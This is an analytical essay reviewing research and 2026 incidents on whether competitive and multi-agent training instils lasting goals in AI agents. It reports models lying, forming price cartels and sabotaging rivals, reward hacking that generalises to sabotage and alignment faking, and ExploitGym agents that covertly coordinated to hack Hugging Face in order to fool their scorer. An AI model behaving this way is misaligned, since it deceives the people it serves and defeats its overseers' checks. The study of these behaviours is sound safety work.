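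It is also unclear how much of the increase came from competition. Both training methods use the audience's choice between two versions, and El and Zou compare the trained models with untrained ones. A useful control would be a model trained on randomly chosen versions of its own messages. If its misrepresentation also rose, competition would not be the cause. This is a real possibility because Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 57% although the model hardly became any better at selling.

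Deception may also have helped the models make sales. The simulated customers based their choices on the pitches, so an invented detail could make a product more attractive without anyone objecting. El and Zou note that real people could use outside knowledge to punish such inventions. When real people compared product descriptions, they chose the trained Llama model's over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. But the models were still doing the task they had trained on, with new products, so they may have learned that exaggeration sells without acquiring a broader goal of deceiving people or of winning.

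### Honesty before and after games of deception

Testing agents outside the training task can reveal more about the goals they acquired. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on three games with hidden roles. In Werewolves, for instance, two players secretly kill the villagers, who try to identify them and vote them out. The model first learned to imitate winning turns by stronger models, then trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for winning and a penalty for losing. It played both the honest majority and the hidden minority, always against the larger model Gemma-3-27B.

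Afterwards, He and colleagues gave it AI-LieDar, a test with conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a known fault in a product. Another language model played the person asking and judged the answers in 290 conversations:

| Stage of training | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitation | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
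| After 180 updates on games | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 updates on games | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

After training on games that reward deception, the model replaced many of its outright lies with partial ones, in which it concealed something or avoided the question. The change in truthful answers was too small to distinguish from chance.

This matches what the model had learned in the games. As a hidden player, it told fewer lies that others could disprove but more often accused players it knew to be innocent. These accusations rose from 22% of its speeches after imitation to 40% after 240 updates. An accusation is only an opinion, so nothing on record can prove it false. The model may have learned a general preference for deception that is hard to check, though the match could also be a coincidence. Longer training also made it worse at unfamiliar games, and it sometimes did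 nothing on its turn in the conversations, so some of its vagueness may be a loss of skill. Training another copy for equally long on games without deception would help separate these explanations.

Rewarding the model for winning made it more open in roles where it had allies to inform and more manipulative in roles where it had something to hide. For example, a villager called the Seer can secretly learn other players' identities. After training, the model announced what it had learned as the Seer more often, because the other villagers could use the information. This supports Ngo's view that interaction matters a great deal, but it doesn't settle whether either tendency became a goal.

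The deception may also have been specific to one opponent. After 180 updates, the model's win rate as a hidden player rose from 51.9% to 74.4% against Gemma but stayed at 37.5% against a model it had never met, though its gains in the honest majority carried over to the new opponent. He and colleagues also tried self-play, but the model's output broke down after about 90 updates. Their honesty results therefore come from training in which the model controlled only one player.

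### How cheating in one task can spread

Anthropic found a much wider effect in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), although its model had no opponents. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in additional training documents or in the prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's training where the cheats worked. For example, the model could end a test program early so that the code appeared to have passed every test.

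The model learned to cheat and also began to do things that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. In about half of its answers to a simple question about its goals, its reasoning included pretending to have the goals its developers wanted. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts improved its behaviour in similar chats, but the model still misbehaved on longer tasks with tools.

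The researchers then changed the prompt in the coding tasks to say that cheating was acceptable there. The model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. Apparently, cheating against instructions teaches a model something more general about what kind of system it is than cheating with permission does.

This reward was an imperfect measure of good code, not meant as a training device like virtual food. But the experiment matters for Ngo's goal claim because the reward and the behaviour in training stayed almost the same while the wider effects changed greatly. The meaning of an action can evidently influence what a pretrained model learns from being rewarded for it. This might also explain why He and colleagues' model didn't start to tell more outright lies. The rules of Werewolves allow players to lie, so a lie there resembles cheating with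 permission. He and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they could by describing the same game to the model as a real investigation in which lying is wrong.

### Cooperation when it no longer pays

Surplus keys helped reveal agents' goals because the keys were no longer useful. Researchers can similarly test why an agent cooperates by using a game with a known last round. In that round, an agent that values cooperation for its own sake still has a reason to cooperate, but one that cooperates only to keep its partner friendly does not.

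*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) applies this test to released models from several companies. Anthropic's most advanced models cooperated in the last round more than half the time, whereas people typically do so 10 to 20% of the time. The models' written reasoning also mentioned fairness and mutual benefit. The paper interprets this as the models valuing cooperation for its own sake, probably because of how Anthropic trained them.

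A habit of cooperating, perhaps copied from text about fairness, would look the same in the last round. The models also come from different companies, so they differ in many ways besides their training on cooperation. Running the test on one model before and after multi-agent training would be more informative. It could show, for instance, whether selfish learners like those of Weis and colleagues come to value cooperation itself or only use it as a means to other goals.

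Agents' messages to each other may be a poor guide to their goals. In *Even More Deception* (2026), researchers changed the objectives of some language model agents in a deception game, making them benevolent, selfish or malevolent. This affected the agents' strategies and who won, but the changes were hard to detect from the agents' public messages alone. The researchers knew the agents' objectives because they had chosen them, but when agents acquire goals in training, nobody has a known set of goals to check against.

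### Changing the reward and keeping the game

The fair test of the goal claim swaps food for coloured stones and keeps the rules of competition, and few experiments come close to it. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) comes close by training copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with different objectives on the same social dilemmas. In one of these games, agents that learned from the sum of both players' rewards became cooperative. Agents that learned only from their own rewards exploited others when they could.

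Changing the reward had a large effect, although the rules of the game stayed the same. But adding up the rewards turned rivals into partners, and an effect of that kind is compatible with the goal claim. The published comparison also covers only behaviour in the games and did not test what the agents would pursue elsewhere.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) varied the training objective for models that deal with customers on behalf of a business. One model deceived customers in 21% of cases before this training, 23 to 25% after training that favoured the business, and 17 to 18% after training that favoured honesty. These differences are small for opposite objectives, and the uncertainty for one of the honesty methods ranged from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 12. Earlier training may have already fixed the model's tendencies, as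 Ngo would expect, or the new training may have been too weak to change much.

A result from simulated driving suggests that a small amount of other data can have a large effect. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), cars trained purely by self-play sometimes drove aggressively and squeezed through narrow gaps. When the researchers combined about 60 years of simulated driving with 30 minutes of recorded human driving, the cars waited for others to pass. The ratio was roughly one minute of human driving to a million minutes of self-play, a far smaller share than the 1% of training that Ngo compared to fine-tuning. But the human data guided the cars while they were learning from self-play, whereas Ngo was worried about motives that are already in place when fine-tuning begins. Thirty minutes of human driving might do much less for a car that has already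 learned to drive aggressively over 60 years of self-play.

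## Evidence from AI companies' own systems

The experiments on acquired goals mostly used small models in purpose-built tasks. In 2026, AI companies and outside investigators reported on the behaviour of far more capable models towards rivals, partners and copies of themselves. These models are closer to the AGI that Ngo had in mind, but their developers disclose little about their training, so it is hard to trace a behaviour to a particular reward.

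### Rival vending machines

The AI security company Andon Labs tests models by having them run a simulated vending machine business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a version in which a model spends a simulated year ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers, some of which try to exploit it. The model's score is the money it ends up with, averaged over five runs. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and compete with each other.

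According to Futurism, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro ended with just under $5,500. In the Arena, Opus 4.6 organised a cartel to fix the price of water, sent rivals to expensive suppliers and denied it, and took advantage of competitors in trouble.

Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that Claude often lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in the Arena. Anthropic attributed this to training in business skills and training to resist agents that try to deceive or exploit the model. Anthropic left this training out of Claude Opus 4.8, and Anderson reports that the behaviour disappeared.

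The comparison between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 is close to a controlled one. They are successive models from one company, they ran the same kind of business, and Anthropic removed a specific part of the training because it had linked that part to misconduct. The two models are better matched than the trained and untrained models in *Moloch's Bargain*.

"Disappeared" is too strong, however. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception or power-seeking by the new model, but it still joined price cartels, only less often than earlier models. The misconduct also came back in later models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls Claude Fable 5 a step back towards the earlier ones, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports similar conduct by Claude Opus 5:

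| Model | Time of report | Conduct | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | Some cartels, no deception found | Lower than earlier models |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | Deception, power-seeking and more cartels | Not compared here |
| Opus 5 | August 2026 | Invented supplier bids, broken truces and ignored refunds | Record average balance of $11,182 |

In one set of simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, according to NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about one time in ten.

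The later models affect the comparison differently depending on how Anthropic trained them. If it again left out the business and adversarial training, something else can produce the same conduct. If it restored that training, the conduct returned with it, which would strengthen the case that the training causes it. A similar question applies to the earlier models, because Opus 4.6 was fixing prices and misleading rivals before Opus 4.7 existed.

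### What the comparison leaves out

Anthropic removed practice in business and practice against adversaries together, so the comparison doesn't show which one caused the misconduct. Only the second is close to Ngo's idea of agents that learn by competing. The models may also differ in other ways. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 leaps forward* mentions that Anthropic fine-tuned Opus 4.8 to follow Claude's constitution, a set of principles for its behaviour. More or better training of this kind could also have made the model more honest. A proper experiment would train several copies of a model in the same way, except for leaving one component out of some of them, and test them all.

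The instructions are another complication because they tell the model to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance, according to Claude World, an unofficial site about Claude. A model that fixes prices under this instruction may be doing what it thinks the user wants. Opus 4.6 also showed signs of knowing it was in a simulation, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. It might treat lying to a simulated supplier as part of a game, like lying in Werewolves.

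Opus 4.8 was given these instructions too, so they don't easily explain why it behaved better than Opus 4.7. The difference probably comes from training, and this part of the result supports Ngo. Opus 4.7 was also a finished product, so whatever honesty training Anthropic had given it had not removed the misconduct. But Ngo's claim about goals concerns motives that survive later training, and if the business training came last, there was little later training that could have removed the misconduct.

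The misconduct could also be a habit that appears only when a model is told to make money. To find out whether Opus 4.7 had acquired a broader goal, researchers would have to test it where cartels and unpaid refunds bring no profit, much as Langosco and colleagues gave their agent more keys than it needed. The Arena tests behaviour in only one context, which closely resembles the training that apparently caused it.

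The training also seems to have been useful. Opus 4.8 earned less than Opus 4.7 in the simulation, and Anthropic found it somewhat less robust in several kinds of task, including resisting prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material that the model reads. This fits the idea that practice against adversaries makes a model harder to fool. But Opus 4.8 also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, a different Andon Labs test, so the lack of business practice may not explain the whole decline.

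### Agents that were supposed to work alone

Unintended cooperation had a much more serious result in July 2026. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether agents can exploit a given software flaw. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some discovered they could leave messages for each other in a shared internal service.

About 1,200 agents used this message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning.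 OpenAI learned of its agents' role a week after the break-in, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The agents showed several of the skills that Ngo hoped to get from a food world. They divided the work, offered expertise in exchange for help, and developed rules for sharing equipment. Two agents independently had the idea of a personal mailbox, and the second one's version spread. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. But agents also sometimes ignored requests to wait or overwrote each other's work. These examples don't show that training with other agents produced the skills, because a capable model can also learn about mailboxes and signatures from text.

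### What the agents seemed to want

Many of the agents had an impossible task. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from this group. Instead of giving up, the agents looked for a way to fool the program that would score them. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring program worked.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

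| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Get information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Reset the software it was supposed to attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check the labels in detail, but 97 out of 100 is a clear result even if some labels are wrong. It suggests that most agents were trying to get a passing score. This was an evaluation, so high scores didn't reinforce any behavior. The agents had probably learned to pursue scores during training and continued to do so. This behavior is more like that of a fitness-seeker than that of Ngo's collector of resources.

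Most of the agents had already found a correct answer by cheating, but they kept working because they believed the scorer would also check how they had found it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the extra work. Their mistake makes it hard to say that they wanted credentials or access as ends in themselves. Two thirds did want credentials or access, but expected these to help with the scorer, and Bostrom's argument about useful means is enough to explain that.

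Some agents, however, apparently cared about more than their own score. They volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own run but might help others learn how the scoring worked. One agent with a lot of its budget left considered ending its run early for the group and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." It also reasoned that its chances might already be close to zero, so it may have had little to lose. Another agent proposed a similar experiment but deleted its own version shortly before submitting its answer, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

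OpenAI had not designed any reward for these agents to give each other, but many shared discoveries that were of no use for their own tasks. Helping other agents may have become a goal. The sharing could also be a habit from training, or a reasonable strategy for agents that mostly needed the same trick to pass. A revealing test would check whether an agent that has finished its own task still helps another agent that can never return the help.

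### Did teamwork training cause it?

OpenAI trains its models to work together when it provides a collaboration tool, which lets one agent delegate parts of a task to subagents, as Kimi K2.5 does. When OpenAI reviewed earlier training, it found rare cases of agents collaborating without the tool. One agent would leave a note in a shared place, often only as a reminder to itself. Another would find the note, infer that other agents were present, and post a request for help there.

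OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from training with the collaboration tool, where working with others helps. Training then reinforced this behaviour. During one run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more common.

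Anderson adds that OpenAI considers subagent training an important reason agents deferred to each other. A subagent's job is to carry out what an orchestrator asks, so it could easily learn to treat a message from another agent as an instruction. In one case, an agent paused because it recognised that attacking a real company was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission. Wijk and colleagues also found that nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work, directly or through other agents, from a single coordinating agent.

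This is the companies' best evidence for the mechanism behind Ngo's goal claim, since the habit of seeking allies apparently spread from tasks with a collaboration tool to tasks without one. But OpenAI's evidence is a trend during training, without a comparison like the one between Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The obvious control would be to run the same evaluation on a similar model that had never trained with the collaboration tool. Wijk and colleagues can't provide this comparison because their agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

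According to Anderson, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate between runs in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. This is weak evidence about other models. He thinks Anthropic probably uses subagent training too. If it doesn't, any training in which help raises a model's score may teach it to recruit help. Anderson would find that more worrying, because developers couldn't prevent it just by changing how they train subagents.

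Goals could also change through interaction after training. Anderson argues that agents with ambitious goals have more reason to recruit others, so the groups that form will tend to be ambitious, and that groups that survive attempts to remove them will tend to be persistent and harder to detect. The incident fits only part of this argument. Agents built a new message board after OpenAI unknowingly erased an earlier one, but their aim throughout was to pass a test. Anderson's argument is speculative, but it describes a way for interaction to shape goals that is missing from both Ngo's argument and the behavioural selection model.

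### How much the test conditions mattered

OpenAI ran the evaluation without many of the safeguards it uses in its products. The programs that monitor agents' reasoning weren't running, which explains why nobody stopped the agents but not why they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

Other conditions could have affected the agents' choices. OpenAI had switched off its filters for dangerous cybersecurity requests, and Anderson notes that the models were less likely to refuse such work. The agents also had very large reasoning budgets, and the more they reasoned, the more likely they were to join the message board. In a later test, OpenAI gave models the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT, and their tendency to break into computer systems during ExploitGym fell by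 a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

An effect this large suggests that the behaviour depended heavily on context. An agent with a lasting goal might still obey clear instructions when it expects supervision, but an agent that does whatever seems to be expected in each situation would show the same drop. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often planned to deceive the automatic scorer but rarely discussed hiding from people. This favours the second, simpler explanation in one respect, because Ngo's deceptive CEO would have had to hide from people.

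Some agents read the board, called the activity unethical and left. One asked for permission to email the owner of a dataset, and another vetoed the idea as manipulation. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined it. Only a handful considered telling a human, and none did.

The evidence about motives comes partly from OpenAI itself. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the independent investigation, and it removed some details of how the main model was trained. The investigators say that they marked any removal that was important to their conclusions. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticises OpenAI's own technical report for quoting almost none of the agents'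 reasoning. OpenAI's shorter public account quotes some, but readers can't check how typical the quotations are.

Anthropic's account of Opus 4.8 has a similar weakness. Andon Labs observed the misconduct independently, but only Anthropic could link it to particular training. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic's reassurances sometimes claim more than its evidence supports, partly because a model may notice that it is being tested. But both companies published findings that reflect badly on their own training, which makes it less likely that they invented the link to training.

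### Three agents with conflicting instructions

Models can also work against each other without being specifically trained to. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of one Claude model worked on the same program. Anthropic told each copy to rewrite it in a different programming language and told none of them about the others. The copies had four hours, and Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model it tested.

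All the models soon assumed that somebody was deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage each other. They shut down each other's programs, disabled accounts and disguised their own work as somebody else's. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one copy locking out the others or with no settlement. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although the copies often locked each other out first. In several runs, the copies agreed to test which language gave the fastest program and let the winner keep its version. The Rust copy looked for a measure that would seem neutral but favour Rust.

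Opus 4.8 also took part, and one of its copies planned to disguise its program for attacking rivals as a harmless monitoring tool. Anthropic had removed the business and adversarial training from Opus 4.8, and Andon Labs had found no deception in its vending business, but the model could still deceive rivals when its instructions clashed with theirs. Either that training was only one cause of such behaviour, or removing it helped mainly in business settings.

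The experiment provides little evidence about the goal claim because the conflicting goals came from the instructions. A copy that fights for Rust in one run would fight for another language in the next if assigned it. Mythos 5's losing copies even gave up their assignments after the speed test, so they weren't deeply attached to these goals. The copies did bring their own way of pursuing a goal against opposition, which differed a lot between models. A company might therefore be able to train this behavior, but the experiment doesn't show which training caused the differences.

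Anthropic found another kind of context-dependent behaviour in a pricing game. Three to eight agents sold the same product, and each tried to maximise its own profit. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and matched each other's public prices to the penny when they didn't. No agent needed a lasting preference for collusion to do this, since high prices were profitable for all of them. The agents were also very similar, and Anthropic found that such agents often make the same choice independently. This hurt them in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where they all defected at the same time.

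### Changes to the training

After the July incident, OpenAI began building training tasks that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, including those from persuasive other agents. It also plans to reward models for recognising that a task is broken or impossible and stopping safely. The second change addresses the pressure that made agents look for help, and would be useful even if they had learned nothing harmful from teamwork.

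The first change is closer to what Anthropic removed from Opus 4.8, since both train a model to withstand other agents. Refusing a stranger's order is a narrower skill than running a profitable business among cheats, so OpenAI's training won't necessarily lead models to lie or form cartels. But Anderson warns that agents trained to resist exploitation might also hold more tightly to their current goals and become harder for people to correct. Testing only whether the new models ignore rogue messages wouldn't detect this, so OpenAI would also have to test how they treat rivals and whether they still stop when an authorised person tells them to.

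## Proposals for shaping the agents' goals

OpenAI created its new training tasks in response to misconduct it had already seen. Ngo wanted to influence an agent's goals much earlier, while it is still competing for virtual food, because he expected motives formed at that stage to outlast fine-tuning. He made several proposals for doing this but presented no experiments, though later research bears on some of them.

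### What would a penalty punish?

The obvious approach is to add an auxiliary reward that penalises bad behaviour:

$$r=r_{\mathrm{food}}-\lambda\,p$$

Here $p$ is 1 when the agent does something bad and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Somebody has to decide what counts as bad. For an AI that works as a CEO, this question is difficult but makes sense, since some actions, such as embezzling, are clearly bad. Researchers have proposed ways to help people judge work they couldn't assess alone, such as having two AIs debate whether it is good.

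In a simulated world where agents gather food, there may be no right answer to whether designers should penalise theft. When one agent steals berries from another, nobody loses anything of value, and the victim learns to hide its food. Penalising theft might prevent agents from learning some of the skills the simulation is supposed to produce, but allowing it might produce an agent that likes stealing. As Ngo points out in *Multi-agent safety*, the simulated tasks don't correspond to anything we care about, so they provide no standard for good conduct.

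He therefore suggests judging a training objective by the motives agents have after training, regardless of what they do in the simulation. Most of all, he wants them to be motivated to obey humans.

### Orders that conflict with the agent's motives

Ngo proposes putting people, or characters representing them, into the simulated world to give orders. Agents would receive a large reward for obeying and a large penalty for disobeying. The orders should often conflict with what the agents already want, so that no other motive leads to the same behaviour as obedience.

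When only five in 100 situations could distinguish a gatherer that wants food from one that wants possessions, about a third of small batches failed to show the difference. If half of all orders require the agent to give something up, there is only about a one-in-a-million chance that 20 random orders will include none of these.

The orders needn't resemble useful work. Ngo suggests including some that we would object to in the real world, such as burning a village's food, since an agent that obeys even these orders probably isn't following some other motive. Training a pretrained language model this way could be risky, because it might learn that it is the kind of system that does harm. Telling the model that the setting is only a simulation might prevent this, as permission to cheat did in Anthropic's experiment, but the model might then learn to obey only in simulations.

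Readers of the post raised practical problems. If a program rewards agents for obeying the order "jump" by measuring how long they are off the ground, they may learn to leap off cliffs or climb trees. Ngo replied to another reader that he means obedience to the spirit of an order, but somebody has to judge that, because a simple program can't. Agents could also exploit each other's obedience by climbing a tree and shouting "bring food". Training would then favour agents that obey only orders given in exactly the familiar format, which real people might not use.

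A more fundamental objection is that an agent might obey only to survive or to get resources. This objection applies Ngo's own argument about the CEO to his solution. Learning that obedience is useful could be easier for the agent than acquiring obedience as a new goal. Ngo agreed that this is a concern but gave two replies. First, training on orders might begin 20% of the way through training, whereas fine-tuning a CEO is more like starting at 99%, so obedience would get 80 times as much training. Second, orders can directly oppose the agent's earlier motives, which is much harder to arrange in a CEO's job.

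Starting the training early is a better safeguard against pretended obedience than giving opposing orders, because an agent that is still fairly simple may not be able to plan to deceive its trainers. Opposing orders remove cruder motives. An agent that grabs food whenever it can, for example, will fail when told to give food away. But an agent that obeys so that its trainers leave its goals alone will give food away every time they ask. Ngo's proposal therefore depends on obedience becoming one of the agent's goals before the agent can reason about its own training.

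### A worker that has to listen

Later in 2020, Ngo proposed building obedience into the agents' roles. A planner receives detailed instructions for a task it can't do alone. A worker can act but sees only short commands or feedback from the planner, not the instructions. Both get the same reward. The instructions change even during an episode, and each worker trains with many planners on many kinds of task.

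Suppose an episode in the food world has three parts, each worth one point. The planner's instructions are to fill a barn with berries, then to throw the berries into the river, and finally to wait by an oak while a rival group takes the remaining berries. The worker learns of each change only through the planner's commands. This is how workers with different motives would score:

| What the worker wants | Fill the barn | Empty the barn | Wait by the oak | Total |
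|---|---|---|---|---|
| To carry out the current command | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| As much food as possible | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| To beat the rival group | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| To complete its first task and keep it completed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The shared reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| To keep its own goals until training ends | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The design penalises attachment to food, winning or an old plan, even though all of these help in many tasks. Because the planners vary, the worker also can't learn one planner's habits and then ignore its commands. But the design can't penalise a worker for wanting the shared reward. If such a worker did better in an episode by disobeying, training would reinforce the disobedience.

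How much the worker can see therefore matters. Suppose the planner's commands are wrong 10% of the time and the worker can recognise half of these mistakes. The highest-scoring worker then disobeys 5% of commands. Ngo suggests hiding most of the world from the worker so that obeying is nearly always its best choice. He also suggests tasks that need large-scale coordination, and a permanent record that agents can read and write, so that they gain more from listening to others. These measures make obedience more useful, but a worker that learns to obey because it knows less than its planner may stop obeying when it knows more.

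The worker could also learn to obey artificial planners but not people. Ngo would include some people in training, though he expects them to be too expensive to use in more than a small minority of it. Planners and workers may also invent their own language. One reader suggested penalising messages that a language model doesn't recognise as English, but pointed out that a planner could still hide a code in the first letters of ordinary words.

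The opposite failure is a worker that obeys too many planners. OpenAI thinks subagent training, which has a similar division of roles, helped make its agents defer to each other during the attack on Hugging Face. This is a serious problem for Ngo's design, because training with many planners encourages a worker to obey whoever gives commands. It is also a problem for the test he recommends, which puts an AI in a new simulated world with unfamiliar AIs and counts cooperation, especially through obedience, as evidence of safety. OpenAI's agents might well have passed that test. Designers could add impostors whose commands the worker should ignore, but the worker would then have to learn who has authority as well as how to obey.

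### Who meets whom

Ngo's interest in changing the structure of training came partly from the evolution of altruism. In *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, Fletcher and Doebeli (2009) argue that altruism can evolve if altruists receive enough help from those around them. This usually happens through assortment, in which cooperators meet other cooperators more often than they would by chance.

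They use a game with groups of $N$ players. Each cooperator pays a cost $c$ to produce a larger benefit $b$, which the whole group shares equally. Defectors pay nothing but get the same share. Let $e_C$ be the average number of cooperators among a cooperator's partners, and $e_D$ the average number among a defector's partners. Cooperators do better on average if

$$\frac{e_C\,b}{N}+\frac{b}{N}-c>\frac{e_D\,b}{N},\qquad\text{or}\qquad e_C-e_D>\frac{cN}{b}-1$$

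In groups of five with $b=3$ and $c=1$, a cooperator gets back only 0.6 of the 1 it contributes, so it loses out if everyone meets partners at random. The right-hand side is 2/3, so cooperators' average number of cooperating partners must exceed defectors' by at least 2/3. If cooperators have three such partners and defectors have two, cooperators earn $4\times 0.6-1=1.4$ and defectors earn $2\times 0.6=1.2$. Defectors still earn more than cooperators within any mixed group. Cooperators can earn more on average only because they are more often in groups with many cooperators.

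In nature, relatives may help each other because they live close together or recognise each other. Ngo also lists costly signals, knowledge of past behaviour and the freedom to choose partners as aids to cooperation. Someone designing a simulated world could control all of these. For instance, agents that could see each other's intentions would find it easier to avoid exploiters. Ngo regards such changes as illustrations of what an environment's structure can do, and doesn't think they are reliable enough to make AGI safe.

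Natural selection and reinforcement learning may respond differently to assortment. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) tested assortment in Cleanup and Harvest by grouping agents with others that had recently been about as cooperative. Groups of agents that learned only from their own rewards earned about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest, the same as with random partners. Assortment worked very well when each agent also had an evolved reward that depended on how the others were doing. Random grouping worked equally well when all agents in a game used the same evolved reward, selected for the group's total.

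Partner choice can work without a social reward, however. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, analysed learners that play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and stay with a partner only if both cooperated. Defecting always earns $c$ more in the current round, while a partner's cooperation is worth $b$. Over two rounds, the average advantage of cooperating is

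$$\Delta G=b\,\mathrm{Var}(x)-2c$$

where $x$ is an agent's probability of cooperating and $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is its variance across the population. The $2c$ is what an agent gives up by cooperating twice. The other term is the benefit of keeping a partner that has just cooperated and is therefore more likely than a random one to cooperate again.

With $b=10$ and $c=1$, if half the agents always cooperate and half never do, the variance in their cooperation rates is 0.25 and cooperating gains 0.5. If all agents cooperate half the time, the variance is zero and cooperating loses 2, because a new partner is just as good as the old one. Since the variance can't exceed 0.25, $b$ must be more than eight times $c$ in a two-round game, but a smaller ratio is enough in longer games. When $b$ is large enough, cooperation increases but doesn't become universal. If agents always stay or always switch,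 the population ends up defecting.

The two studies may differ because of when partners change. In Russell and colleagues' model, an agent that cooperates gets better partners later in the same episode, so its learning method can connect cooperating with getting better partners. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, better partners came in later games, probably too late for an agent's own learning to account for them. A designer who wants assortment to influence learners should therefore make its benefits arrive quickly.

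Researchers have also tried similar mechanisms with language models. In *CoopEval* (2026), a reputation system moved mixed groups of models from 7% to only 23% of the way to the best collective result, while contracts achieved 80%. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, in which the more successful half of the agents survived each of ten generations and gave advice to newcomers. Cooperation increased among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o. The experiment couldn't rule out that the models' strategies would have become more or less cooperative regardless of which agents survived.

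*Social niche construction and evolutionary transitions in individuality* notes that assortment is enough to stabilise cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but not in all two-player games. For instance, pairing two cleaners leaves nobody to pick apples. Where assortment does work, it makes cooperation more rewarding, so an agent may still cooperate only for the reward.

### Leaving competition behind

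If competition creates dangerous motives, a designer might use it only at the start. Ngo ranked four kinds of training from safest to most dangerous: answering questions in text, limited tasks such as games, general tasks in large simulations, and competition between agents. He thought the most dangerous kinds were also the easiest ways to reach AGI. He proposed starting with competition and moving the agent to safer training each time it became capable enough.

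This works only if safer training is hard mainly for beginners. Ngo argued that a capable agent explores well enough to learn from rare rewards, and that designers can keep making language tasks harder. He gave the example of Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before she was two but later earned a degree and wrote 12 books. He thought she could learn from so little information because evolution had already prepared her brain. An AI prepared in a rich simulated world might likewise continue learning from text alone.

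AI development has mostly gone in the opposite direction, with language models such as Kimi K2.5 starting with text and learning to act later. As a result, starting with safer training was less difficult than Ngo expected. He had already noticed this order in the language models of the time.

Ngo's graded curriculum also conflicts with his argument about the CEO. If early motives survive later training, an agent that begins with competition would likely keep its competitive motives in the safer stages. Ngo acknowledged this and suggested finding the part of the network responsible for pursuing goals, removing it, and letting the agent develop new motives in safer training. He hoped fairly crude methods would be enough, as they might be for locating the parts of the human brain most involved in motivation. This would work only if goals are stored separately from the agent's knowledge of the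 world, which he listed as a question for future experiments. If the same parts of the network both plan and understand other agents, removing the dangerous goals would also remove much of what the competition was supposed to teach.

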